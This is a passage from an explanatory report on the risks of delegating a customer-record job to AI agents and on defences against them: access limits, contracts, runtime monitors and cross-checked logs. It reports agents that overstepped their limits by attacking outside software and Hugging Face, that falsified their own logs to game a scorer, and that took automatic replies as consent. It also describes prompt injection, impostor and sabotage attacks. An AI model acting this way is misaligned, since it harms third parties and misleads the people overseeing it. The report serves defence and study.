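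A market can also count failures more heavily than successes. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) proposes this for agents that report others' misconduct, because with equal weights an agent could file two false reports for every true one and still keep some of its reputation. Applied to delegates, the same weighting would also lower the scores of honest ones that sometimes fail. If each failure counts ten times, a cleaner that gets 46 of 50 jobs right scores 46 ÷ (46 + 40), or 53%. A malicious client's false complaint would also count ten times as much.

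A slowly growing limit on trust controls how much A can lose. Suppose the market lets an agent take jobs worth up to 20% of its verified past work. After its 20 small jobs, B could take a job worth at most $20, not $1,000. Even if it always took the largest job allowed, it would need 22 more successes, worth about $5,400 in total, to qualify for the $1,000 job. An honest newcomer has to wait just as long, and clients with large jobs have fewer agents to choose from.

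The limit must also apply to the total value of B's unfinished work across all clients. If it applied to each contract separately, B could accept $1,000 jobs from 50 clients on the same day and cheat all of them before the first complaint appeared on B's record. The market can enforce a total limit only if it sees every contract B accepts.

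## What a malicious delegate can do and how limited access reduces the damage

A can choose its delegate carefully and still have its customer list leaked. Suppose B delivers a clean file and A pays the $100. A month later, the retailer's customers receive fake invoices that show their correct names and addresses. The list has leaked, possibly through B, which had a copy.

### A hostile owner, a hijacked agent or an agent that went too far

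B's owner may have bid for the job in order to steal the list, or the owner may be honest and somebody else may have taken control of B. For example, the delivery notes in one of the 2,000 records could contain a sentence that reads like an instruction to send the file to a stranger. B might obey, because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) points out that the attacker needs no access to the agent itself, only control of something the agent will read. Any customer who can fill in the retailer's order form could plant such a sentence.

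There may also have been no attack. B may have failed to find 300 addresses in its usual sources and uploaded the whole list to a public look-up site to finish the task. Its owner didn't ask for this and may not know it happened.

In each case, A sees a good file and then a leak. To find the cause, A would need B's instructions, a log of B's actions and everything B read, most of which B's owner holds. A thief could plant the sentence in its own copy of the records and present it as proof of innocence.

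As with careless work, the remedy depends on the cause. A penalty may deter a thief, but if an honest owner's agent is treating customer records as instructions, the owner has to prevent that. Clearer orders may restrain an agent that goes too far, but they won't stop a thief. Limiting access helps in all these cases because B cannot leak a field it never received.

### How each harm would show

Data theft is hard to notice because copying a list doesn't change it. To detect it, A can add a few invented customers to B's copy, with e-mail addresses that appear nowhere else. If a message arrives at one of those addresses, somebody has leaked B's copy, though it could have been C or an intruder on B's network rather than B.

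Subtle corruption changes the file only slightly. B might correct 1,990 addresses and change the other ten to places where an accomplice can collect the parcels. Complaints would come weeks later and seem to be about ordinary delivery mistakes. The pattern reveals the fraud, because the wrong addresses would belong to people who order expensive goods, whereas careless errors affect customers at random. B can pick out those people only if A lets it see their order histories.

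A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. B could leave one in something that A will run, such as a script for cleaning next month's records. The script might do its job properly for a year, so to find the backdoor, A would have to notice that the script also contacts an unknown server or opens files unrelated to addresses.

B can also waste the retailer's money, for instance by repeating paid look-ups on the retailer's account. The bill then rises while the number of finished records stays the same. A software fault produces the same signs, so waste is weak evidence of malice.

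Finally, B may deceive whoever checks the work. It could hand in a log of 2,000 look-ups after making only 400, or hide a note in the file telling A's checking program that the data have already passed. The best sign of deception is a conflict between B's account and a record B didn't write, such as C's invoice for 400 look-ups. An agent can also give a false account without a hostile owner. In one ordinary run that Bappy and colleagues examined, an agent credited its conclusion to a search agent, but the log contained no call to that agent.

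### Experiments with a saboteur in the team

The damage one malicious agent can do depends heavily on how the work is organised. *Who's the Mole?* (2025) describes tests in which researchers planted secretly malicious agents in teams of language models working on six benchmarks. Performance fell whether the agents talked freely, worked in layers or followed a coordinator. One tactic was to reword the task gradually until the other agents were solving a slightly different problem. In open-ended writing tasks, performance fell most in teams without a coordinator. A coordinator limited the damage because it controlled the plan and the final decision, but that protection disappears if the coordinator is malicious.

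*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports much less harm. Its teams discussed two survival exercises, in which a group must agree how to rank pieces of equipment by usefulness after a disaster. The researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the result, yet the teams did almost as well as they did without a saboteur. The researchers suspect that the groups compromise between all opinions, which dilutes a saboteur's advice as well as an expert's. This protects A only if several agents judge the same question, so it does not help when B cleans the file alone.

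Bappy and colleagues studied pipelines, in which each agent does one stage of a job and passes the result to the next. Their main concern about identity is that current frameworks recognise an agent by its position in the sequence. Suppose B asks C for an address, the request fails, and B tries again. If B accepts any reply that comes from C's position, it will treat whatever process answers the second request as C. This impostor takes over a name that B already trusts, whereas the false clients described earlier add new names to the market.

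To see whether real systems have this weakness, they went through 147 recorded runs in which people had labelled the errors. They found it in 77 runs, and in 45 runs agents repeated failed calls without checking that the same party answered. No impostor took part in any run, so the counts show only how often one would have had an opportunity. The counts also overstate the risk between agents, because the weakness was most common in programming tasks with only one agent, which was retrying its tools.

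The researchers then built a pipeline of ten agents and replaced some of them with impostors. Later agents accepted and passed on the impostors' false content in 76% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. This attack damaged the final answers less than the other attacks did, because the reviewing agents filtered out some of the false content, but the pipeline recovered fully in at most 22% of cases.

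These percentages are rough. Bappy and colleagues call prompt injection the most effective of their four attacks, although its success rates, 61% to 72%, are the lowest they report. Their total of 1,080 attack runs would fit 30 tasks, but they describe only 20. They also conclude that the choice of model makes no difference to an attack's success, but the formula behind that claim leaves out the model, and they tried only three models. The weakness doesn't depend on any of these numbers, because B cannot know who answered if it never checks. The remedy is for C to sign every reply with the key in its registry entry and for B to check the signature each time, including on retries.

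### Attacks that no owner ordered

In July 2026, agents attacked real people and organisations during AISI's own tests. AISI then built a simulation to see how readily OpenAI's models would do something similar. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave the models a hard security challenge and a list of the parts of the network they were allowed to attack. The internet was not on the list but appeared to be reachable. Most runs started from a summary of many failed attempts. Other language models made up the response to every command, so nothing real was at risk. The researchers also switched off the filters OpenAI normally uses to block such activity.

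Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra tried to insert malicious code into an outside software project in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios, in none. A data cleaner built on Astra would presumably misbehave far less often, because AISI wrote its test scenarios to provoke this behaviour. However, some runs ended while the model was still trying to open a fake account, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

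Clear instructions greatly reduced attacks. When Souly and colleagues added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most in early testing, complete attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. A should therefore include such a sentence in its instructions to B, but should not rely on it alone, because about 8% of runs still ended in a complete attack.

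In the same ten scenarios, Astra also asked for approval for a specific action in 82% of runs and received an automatic reply telling it to continue and use its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as consent, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automatic. The retailer could easily cause the same problem. If A's software answers every question from B with "please continue", B may ask whether it can upload the customer list and take the reply as a yes. It would be safer for the automatic reply to refuse any request for wider access until a person has reviewed it.

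The main doubt about these results is that Astra often suspected a simulation and sometimes gave that as its reason for attacking. It might behave better when it believes the targets are real. Souly and colleagues still find the behaviour worrying, because Astra also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. Some of its evidence for a simulation was also wrong, as when it dismissed a 64-character string as fake because it had counted 63 characters. Astra had also broken its instructions, whether or not the targets were real.

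OpenAI found the opposite in its own tests. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also says in its safety overview that Astra is less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions or get round controls in browsing and office work. Both sets of results may be correct, since the tests differ and AISI built its own around a known failure. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the comparison, but it matters more to A that a model's good record in one setting evidently doesn't carry over to another.

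In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that an internal research model was the main driver.

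Many of the agents had by mistake been given impossible tasks. They looked for ways to get a passing mark anyway, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They also looked for ways to falsify their own action logs, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read those logs. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the logs it evaluated. A would therefore be unwise to accept B's own log as its only evidence of what B did.

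One agent acted as an organiser and handed out hundreds of assignments, which other agents split up and passed on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that started with this organiser. Many agents joined a project that another agent had proposed, which makes it harder to distinguish an agent that goes too far from one that somebody else has led astray.

METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so the exact counts may be somewhat off. But nobody disputes that the attack took place or that OpenAI never ordered it.

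### Limits on a single handover

Under the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder formulated in 1975, a program should have only the rights that its job requires. To clean addresses, B needs names and addresses, but not order histories, telephone numbers or card details. It also doesn't need to change the retailer's database, because it can send back a list of proposed corrections, which A's own software can apply after making a backup.

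The table shows how much each limit reduces the worst-case damage. It assumes that the 2,000 records are part of a database of 40,000 customers that grows by 50 a day, and that B may charge address look-ups at 2 cents each to the retailer's account.

| Limit | Worst case without it | Worst case with it |
|---|---|---|
| B gets a copy of the records it must clean | B copies 40,000 records | B copies 2,000 records |
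| The copy contains only names and addresses | Thieves also get card details and order histories | Thieves get names and addresses |
| B's login to the database expires after a day | B reads 18,250 new records in a year | B reads 50 new records |
| The payment service stops B's look-ups at $50 | B spends $34,560 in a weekend | B spends $50 |
| Ten delegates with different owners get 200 records each | One thief gets 2,000 records | One thief gets 200 records |
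| B proposes changes and A's software applies them | B destroys the live database | A throws away a bad file |

The weekend figure assumes ten look-ups a second for 48 hours. The job needs only $40 of look-ups, so a $50 cap leaves some room for retries. The payment service has to enforce the cap, because B could ignore an instruction to spend no more than $50. The cap also has to apply to B's total spending, or B could make any number of $49 purchases.

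Short-lived access protects only records that B hasn't read yet. B can copy 2,000 records in seconds and keep the copies after its login expires. Expiry is more useful against forgotten credentials. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* reports that an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet and that agents later used them in the break-in. Credentials that expired after a day would probably have stopped working by then.

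Splitting the records can remove the motive for theft as well as limit the loss. If the whole list sells for $500, a packet of 200 records brings about $50. In the earlier example, cheating cost B's owner about $250 in future profit and recovery costs, so stealing the whole list would be profitable but stealing one packet would not. The deterrent works only if A can trace the leak, for example by putting a different invented customer in each packet. Splitting also makes the cleaning harder, because two records for the same customer may end up in different packets, where no delegate can see that they match.

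Masking means hiding or replacing part of the data. For address look-ups, A can remove the names, send only a row number and an address, and then match the answers to the customers itself. Removing duplicates is harder because if A replaces each name with a code, "Jon Smith" and "John Smith" get unrelated codes, and B can no longer see that they may be the same person. A might therefore remove the duplicates itself and hand over only the addresses, though a buyer of the list could still find out who lives at each one.

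Least privilege also assumes that A knows what each permission allows. A may not, so even a permission that looks harmless can need monitoring. In the Hugging Face case, the agents set up their message board using only their permission to install software packages. They created folders in the storage area of a shared package system, and other agents read them. According to METR, the system had not been designed to keep its users apart. The contents list of OpenAI's technical report shows that agents had already used the system to communicate in May, two months before the attack.

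A capable agent may also break through a limit. In December 2026, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* described a test in which GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run cost $168, much less than the $500 the customer list would sell for. The conditions favoured the models because they had no safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended.

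This is a reason to send B a copy instead of letting it into the retailer's network, where it might gain access to everything else. The drawback is that once the file is on B's computer, A can't monitor or cancel B's access to it, as it could with a login. But A still decides what goes into the file, even on the open internet, so a reduced copy seems better for a small job with few sensitive fields.

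### The confused deputy

Even a narrow permission does harm if its holder uses it on behalf of the wrong party. Norm Hardy described this problem in 1988 with the case of a compiler that was allowed to write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. The same folder held the billing records. A user who wasn't allowed to change those records asked the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy because it acts for two parties and can use a permission from one to carry out a request from the other.

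B could become a confused deputy when it deals with C. B is allowed to read the customer records and C is not, but C might claim that it needs a customer's whole record to find an address. If B sends the record, C gets the data without breaking any security. Checking B's identity doesn't help, because the request for the record really does come from B. A safer system would attach a permission to each task, so that when B looks up an address for C, its permission covers only that address and the database refuses to release anything else.

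A is an even more tempting deputy to exploit because it can reach all of the retailer's systems. Suppose B reports that it cannot finish and that A must run a certain repair program first. If A's planning model follows the advice, A runs the program with its own access rights. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose et al., 2026) tested this kind of attack on teams in which a central planner hands out subtasks and revises the plan when a subtask fails. Microsoft's Magentic-One, a team of agents without special defences, blocked only 35.0% of the attacks when it ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and 47.8% on GPT-5.6 Terra.

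In their own system, Kaer, a failing agent picks a reason from a fixed list, such as a missing tool, instead of writing to the planner. The planner then chooses from a fixed set of repairs. Separate software blocks every tool that the current subtask doesn't need, and the system rejects any new plan that breaks the user's rules. Kaer blocked 92.3% of attacks with Sol and 88.0% with Terra, compared with 69.8% and 80.4% for an earlier defence called ControlValve. It also completed more ordinary tasks than ControlValve, though only about 65% of them. Mallick and colleagues designed both the defence and the attacks, so outside attackers might do better against it.

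Most of the attacks that got past Kaer used the agents' finished work, which the basic system doesn't verify. In a further test, adding a language model to check each result raised the share of blocked attacks from about 87% to 96.8%. Access limits cannot replace this check, because the permission B needs to propose new addresses also lets it propose wrong ones.

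## Contract terms and monitoring while the work runs

Limiting B's access prevents some of the harm it could do, but B can still do its permitted work badly, late or not at all. A's contract with B covers these failures if someone can tell whether B has kept to it.

### What makes a term checkable

"Clean the records carefully and respect customers' privacy" is a reasonable instruction but a poor contract term, because A and B could look at the same file and disagree about whether B had complied. A checkable term specifies an event, a threshold, a deadline and the evidence that will determine whether B complied. An example is "B delivers a file that accounts for all 2,000 row numbers by 6 p.m. on Friday, according to the clock on A's server."

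It is easy to write a term and forget what evidence would show that it was met. "B deletes its copy of the records within 24 hours of payment" has a clear event and a deadline, but A cannot observe a deletion on B's computer. B could send the same confirmation message even if it had kept a copy. No monitor can therefore check the term, though it may help the retailer in court if the records later leak.

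*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes a way to write contracts for companies' agents that makes evidence part of the contract. Each contract specifies the sources the agent must consult, a procedure for judging the result, and a set of acceptable outcomes, which can include a justified refusal to answer or a decision to refer the case to a person. In address look-ups, if A accepts only corrected addresses, B has a reason to invent one whenever it finds none. If A also accepts "not found" with a list of the sources B tried, an honest B can report that it found no address without breaching the contract. A would then need to limit such answers, perhaps to 5% of the file, or B could use them to skip every difficult record.

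Terms can allow for partial success. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, give each success criterion a weight and treat the contract as fulfilled when the weights of the criteria met add up to at least a set threshold. The weights and threshold need to be chosen carefully. If A assigns 0.5 to removing duplicates, 0.3 to correct formatting and 0.2 to corrected addresses, and sets the threshold at 0.8, B can ignore the addresses and still fulfil the contract.

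*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) instead allows temporary lapses in what it calls soft terms. An agent satisfies such a term if, with probability at least p, every drop in compliance below 1 − δ ends within k steps. With δ = 0.05 and k = 50, B's formatting could fall below 95% correct as long as it recovered within 50 steps. That is sensible for formatting, but a ban on sharing the customer list needs to be strict because B cannot undo a leak.

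### Splitting a job until each part can be verified

Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which a principal delegates a task only if there is a precise way to verify the result. If verification would be too subjective, costly or complex, the principal splits the task and applies the same rule to each part, until every part can be verified with an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof.

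Agent A could split the cleaning job into standardising the format, merging identical records, looking up addresses and deciding whether similar records belong to the same person. A script can check the format and count identical records. Agent A can compare the addresses with a trusted source, at some cost. But if "Jon Smith" and "John Smith" share an address, they may be one customer or a father and son. Splitting the task further doesn't help because the answer isn't in the data.

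Much valuable work is hard to verify. Tomašev and colleagues give open-ended research as an example, and designing a compelling logo as a task where success is a matter of preference. A research report can have accurate quotations, working references and the right length, and still miss the point. If A delegated only what it could verify, it would have to do the most difficult work itself. If A paid B for passing the checks, B would have little reason to do more than pass them. Each extra part of a task also requires another contract and another check.

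The principle seems more useful as a starting point than as the binding rule that Tomašev and colleagues intend. A can delegate the parts it can verify and keep the decisions it can't. B could merge identical records and return a list of possible matches, such as the two Smiths, for one of the retailer's employees to decide. Tomašev and colleagues expect that work A can neither verify nor keep will need either a highly trusted delegate or expensive oversight.

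### Contracts in the LLM Delegate Protocol

The LLM Delegate Protocol (LDP) is a set of message formats for delegation between language models. Prakash's paper on the provenance paradox adds an optional contract to the LDP message that submits a task. The contract specifies the objective, success criteria, safety constraints, deadline, budget, and how many levels of sub-delegation the principal allows. The budget can be in dollars or in tokens, the small units of text that model providers use to measure usage.

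The contract also has a failure policy. Under "fail closed", the principal's software rejects a result that breaks the contract and reports the type of violation. Under "fail open", it accepts the result and records the violation. In Prakash's example, a delegate summarising a report under a fail-closed contract uses 8,200 tokens, exceeding its budget of 6,000. The software rejects the summary but keeps it. The principal can then read it, accept it anyway or give the task to a cheaper delegate.

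The check takes less than a millionth of a second because the software only compares the result with the deadline and the budget when the result arrives. By then the delegate has already used the tokens, and the software relies on the delegate's own report of how many it used. The software does not evaluate the success criteria, which are ordinary text, and nothing enforces the limit on sub-delegation while the work runs. A delegate that doesn't support contracts ignores them. Prakash acknowledges these limits and describes the contract as a statement of intent that makes later auditing possible. A could rely on the deadline, which it can measure with its own clock, but the other terms would need separate monitors.

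B also needs protection, since A could reject a good file over a small violation and keep the work. Tomašev and colleagues argue that contracts should protect the delegate as carefully as they protect the principal, with compensation for cancelled tasks and a right to renegotiate after unforeseen events. In LDP, the parties would need to add a payment term for rejected work that the principal keeps.

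Ye and Tan enforce budgets during the work. They describe a team whose agents got stuck asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill over eleven days without anyone noticing. In their system, software outside the agent adds up the agent's consumption after every step and stops the agent when it reaches a limit. The software cannot interrupt a call to a language model and can count the tokens only when the call ends. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software stopped it. To stay within 40,000 when one call may use 16,000, A would have to refuse new calls once B had used more than 24,000.

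Budgets can also cut off useful work. On 70 programming problems, agents with limits used 90% fewer tokens than agents without them, but solved 52.9% of the problems compared with 60.0%. Ye and Tan note that the difference is not statistically significant, but a real loss of several points would be hard to detect with only 70 problems. The limited agents also had at most three rounds of revision while the others had six, so the saving does not come from the token budget alone.

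### Five clauses for the record-cleaning job

The table lists five terms that A could put in its contract with B, assuming that B works on a computer A provides, sends all outgoing messages through a gateway A controls, and charges look-ups to the retailer's account at 2 cents each.

| Clause | Evidence | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| B sends data only to C's look-up service, and only addresses without names | The gateway's record of outgoing messages | A filter blocks other destinations and any message that contains a customer's name |
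| Look-ups cost the retailer no more than $50 | The payment service's running total | The payment service refuses any look-up that would take the total above $50 |
| B hands in at least 500 finished records every two hours until the job is done | Files on A's server and their arrival times | A timer counts the new records every two hours |
| Every changed address comes with a receipt signed by C | The receipts and C's public key | A script checks each signature and matches the receipt to the record |
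| By 6 p.m. on Friday, B accounts for all 2,000 row numbers as kept, merged or "not found" | The final file and the server's clock | A script looks for missing row numbers at the deadline |

None of these monitors needs to rely on B's own reports. The gateway and the payment service can also prevent a breach. The timer only reveals a delay, but it may do so early enough for A to hire someone else. A receipt shows that C supplied an address, but A still has to test whether the address is right.

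How A can monitor compliance with the privacy clause depends on where B works. If B insists on using its own computer, A has no gateway to watch and must rely on invented customers planted in the file, which can reveal a leak only after it has happened.

### How a runtime monitor works

A runtime monitor tracks, as events happen, whether a contract still holds. It can be a state machine, which has a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. Suppose B may send data to C only after A has approved C. A monitor for this clause needs three states, and the table shows how each event moves the monitor between them.

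| Current state | If A approves C | If B sends data to C |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Approved | Breached |
| Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Breached | Breached | Breached |

The monitor needs to store only the current state, so a long job doesn't slow it down. It also detects a breach that a simple filter would miss, because sending data to C is wrong only if it happens too early.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that turns written rules into monitors. The rules use terms such as "always", "until" and "eventually", which have exact meanings in a branch of logic that deals with time. Each monitor can both judge a recorded log and check an agent's actions before they take effect. When an action would break a rule, ContrAgent can block it, substitute a safe one or ask a person. It also tells the agent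 what it must do first, such as obtain an approval.

Such a monitor can detect a forbidden act immediately, because nothing B does afterwards can undo the breach. But no log of past events can prove that B has broken a promise to "eventually deliver", because B could still deliver later. ContrAgent treats such a rule as pending until the agent's session ends, then counts it as broken if the agent has not complied. This works when A decides when the session ends, but a stranger could report "still working" for months. A deadline solves the problem by creating a forbidden event, such as A's server having no file at 6 p.m. on Friday.

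ContrAgent also separates the agent's duties from conditions that others must meet. For example, the contract could assume that C's service is available. If the service is down all day, the monitor reports a failed assumption rather than a breach by B. This is fair to an honest delegate but gives a dishonest one an excuse, so A should check for itself whether C's service is available.

### What A can see of B's work

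Tomašev and colleagues describe five choices about monitoring, each with a lighter and a more intensive option. The table applies them to the retailer's job.

| Choice | Lighter option | More intensive option |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome or process | A examines the finished file | A follows the batches and look-ups while B works |
| Indirect or direct | A watches its own server for new records | B answers A's questions or sends progress messages |
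| Black box or white box | A sees what goes into B and what comes out | A can inspect B's reasoning, decisions and memory |
| Open or cryptographic | B shows A its data and intermediate work | B proves that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data |
| Immediate delegate or whole chain | A monitors only B | A also gets signed reports about C |

More intensive monitoring isn't always more reliable. Direct progress messages from B contain more detail than a count of the records on A's server, but B could invent them. If A distrusts B, the count is better evidence, even though it is indirect.

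An agent can also reach a good outcome while breaking the rules. Xiao and colleagues examined 4,464 recorded runs of customer-service tasks to see whether successful agents had followed the rules. In 46% of its successful runs on the telecoms tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini broke a rule about checking a customer's data usage before taking action. Testing only the final result would miss all of these violations, just as A could not tell from a perfect customer file that B had sent names to C. But monitoring the process can also flag many trivial violations. In nearly all of its successful runs, Claude 3.7 broke a rule against writing to the customer and using a tool in the same turn. A should therefore monitor only the steps where a violation would matter.

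B is usually a proprietary agent, so its inner workings and any sub-delegates normally stay hidden from A, as they do under A2A. A can see B's public description, its messages, the files it delivers and its effects on systems that A or a third party controls. B's owner may have good reasons for secrecy, since a competitor could copy B's methods or an attacker could look for weaknesses. If B shares its reasoning, that may give A a lead to follow, but it doesn't prove what B did. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match what happens inside it.

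B might use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show A that it had run an agreed duplicate check on every record, without revealing its intermediate work. But the proof would cover only the calculation, so if C's address list was five years out of date, B could prove that it had used the list correctly and still deliver wrong addresses.

A trusted third party could also inspect B's activity and send A a summary without the confidential details. A and B should agree on the monitoring terms before the work starts, including how often B reports and who may see which data, because A has little bargaining power once B has the file. For a $100 job, regular batches and a record of outgoing messages are probably enough. If B refuses both, A can give it less data or hire another agent.

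### From norms to rules for language-model agents

The idea of monitoring contracts predates language models. Ye and Tan trace it partly to research on normative multi-agent systems, which described the rules for a group of programs as obligations, prohibitions and permissions. Other agents could hold a program to its commitments and penalise it for breaking them. Ruan and Zhang cite ISLANDER/AMELI, a 2001 project, as an early example of shared infrastructure that enforced such rules itself. The execution monitor, which stops a program at its first forbidden action, came from computer security. Ye and Tan take a similar approach because penalties have little effect on agents that exist only for one task.

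*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a simple language for writing rules that software outside the agent can enforce. Each rule consists of a trigger, a condition to check and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, the software checks whether the recipient belongs to the user's family and, if not, asks the user to confirm. The software can also stop the agent, perform a predefined action or tell the model to reconsider.

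The table compares results for AgentSpec and ContrAgent.

| System and test | Effect on unsafe behaviour | Effect on legitimate work | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, risky code | Flagged 333 of 422 programs | Reviewers judged 58 of the 333 harmless | 2.8 ms per check |
| AgentSpec, robot tasks | Completed no hazardous tasks | Safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% | 1.1 ms per check |
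| ContrAgent, live customer service | Safe handling of forbidden tasks rose from 32% to 98% | Success on permitted tasks fell from 91% to 90% | 0.135 s per task |
| ContrAgent, recorded customer service | Caught 75% of violations | Wrongly flagged under 1% of safe runs for 19 of 23 models | Not applicable |
| ContrAgent, recorded prompt injections against GPT-4o | Successful attacks fell from 47.7% to 11.1% | Tasks completed fell from 72.6% to 71.8% | 0.16 ms per call |

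The added time is negligible for agents that run for several seconds or more. Detection is harder to judge. Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevents over 90% of unsafe code, but their count of 333 out of 422 is only 79%. They probably left out two categories in which the agent ran code that didn't contain the intended fault, which raises the share to 91%. They also wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they tested, so an unfamiliar attack might get through more often.

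ContrAgent's results vary just as much. It scored 98% in a live test with Gemini 2.5 Flash but caught only 54.7% of violations in recorded runs of the same model. The two figures measure different things, because the live test also counts it as a success when the model itself refuses a forbidden task. Xiao and colleagues report that most of the missed violations fell outside the rules they had written, and that better reading of the log would have caught hardly any more. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent, so an independent test would be valuable.

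Fixed rules had a clear advantage over the alternatives in the live test. An agent given the rules in its instructions handled 94% of forbidden tasks safely but completed only 64% of permitted ones. A second language model that judged every action matched ContrAgent's 98% on safety but blocked so much that success fell to 24%. With a weaker agent, safety fell to 45% under written instructions but stayed at 98% under ContrAgent.

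Someone still has to write good rules, and Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 model to do it. Its rules caught 87% of risky programs and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. Some were too narrow, protecting only the sensitive files that appeared in the examples, and others were too broad. A rule meant to stop a robot from pouring water on a laptop banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant. If A lets a language model write the clauses for B, a person should test them on ordinary jobs as well as on breaches.

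### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose delegates breach 1% of the 1,000 contracts that a marketplace monitors. The monitor catches 90% of breaches and raises a false alarm on 5% of the contracts that delegates keep. It therefore catches 9 of the 10 breaches but also flags about 50 of the other 990 contracts, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct.

If b is the share of contracts that delegates breach, d the share of breaches the monitor catches and f its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

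b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

| Breaches | Caught | False-alarm rate | Alarms per 1,000 contracts | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 58.5 | 15% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 59.5 | 17% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 18.9 | 48% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 135 | 67% |

Catching every breach hardly raises the share of alarms that are real, while cutting the false alarm rate to 1% more than triples it. The last row shows why tests on mostly dangerous tasks can mislead. About 83% of AgentSpec's alarms on risky code were justified, but every task in that test asked for something risky. With the same rules, a much lower share of alarms would be justified in a market where most delegates are honest.

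Several good monitors can together produce a 5% false-alarm rate. If each of the five clauses in B's contract triggers a false alarm on 1% of honest jobs, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on an honest job is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. Each clause that A adds increases the chance of accusing an honest delegate.

Alarms that are mostly false can still be useful. If reviewing a contract takes $5 worth of a person's time, checking all 1,000 costs $5,000 and finds ten breaches, assuming the reviewer makes no mistakes. Checking only the flagged contracts costs about $290 and finds nine. But if the marketplace automatically cancelled every flagged contract, about 50 honest delegates would lose their jobs along with the nine that had breached.

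The response should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A gateway can block a suspicious message at once, because an honest B can explain and try again. Cancelling the contract should wait for a review. A second automatic monitor could do some of the reviewing, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first, which is less likely if both run on the same model.

The arithmetic also assumes that the delegate doesn't adapt its breaches to the monitor. B's owner can read the contract and knows that 500 records every two hours will satisfy the timer, even if B has invented half of the addresses. A monitor that catches 90% of careless breaches may catch a much smaller share of deliberate ones.

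### Logs that the delegate writes itself

A monitor cannot detect an event that is missing from its log, and if B writes the log, the monitor will also accept records of look-ups that B never made. Xiao and colleagues assume that the software around the agent reports events faithfully, and they do not address how to protect those reports. That assumption is reasonable for a company that runs its own agents, but B's owner controls the software around B and could falsify its reports. The risk remains even if the owner is honest, since agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified some of their own logs without anyone telling them to.

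A can at least detect later changes to B's log by having B send it a digital fingerprint of the log every hour. If B changed an old entry, the fingerprint would change too, so A could detect the alteration when it received the full log. Ruan and Zhang's market similarly requires agents to commit their records before anyone evaluates the work, which stops them from inventing a history to suit the verdict. But the rule does not help if B entered false look-ups from the beginning or left out a message to a data buyer.

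*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes logs that nobody can edit, signed by special hardware. This would help only if the hardware recorded B's actions itself, because a signature on B's own account does not make it true. The paper describes a design and does not test it against a dishonest delegate. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes signed receipts showing that an agent obeyed its owner's rules. But B's owner might permit what A's contract forbids.

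A therefore needs to compare B's log with records that B doesn't control, such as the payment service's charges for look-ups and the gateway's record of outgoing messages. The gateway's record should contain destinations and counts instead of full addresses, or A will have another copy of the customer data to protect.

This comparison fails if B's owner also runs C. C could then charge the retailer for 2,000 look-ups, sign 2,000 receipts and return invented addresses, and its records would match B's. The owner would also collect an extra $40 for work nobody did. A should therefore choose the look-up service, or at least require B to use one whose owner A can identify and tell apart from B's.

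## Checking the finished work

A can't tell from a log of B's actions, even a complete and accurate one, whether the 2,000 addresses are right. Tomašev and colleagues describe four ways to check, which differ mainly in what A has to trust. A can inspect the file directly, ask a trusted third party, demand a cryptographic proof, or have several agents do the work and reward those who give the majority answer.

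### Random samples

Checking a sample requires the least trust, because A picks the records and judges them itself. A needs only a reliable source of correct addresses. That source must not be C, or A would be checking C's work against the same mistakes.

If a share f of the records is bad, the chance that k random checks find at least one bad record is about

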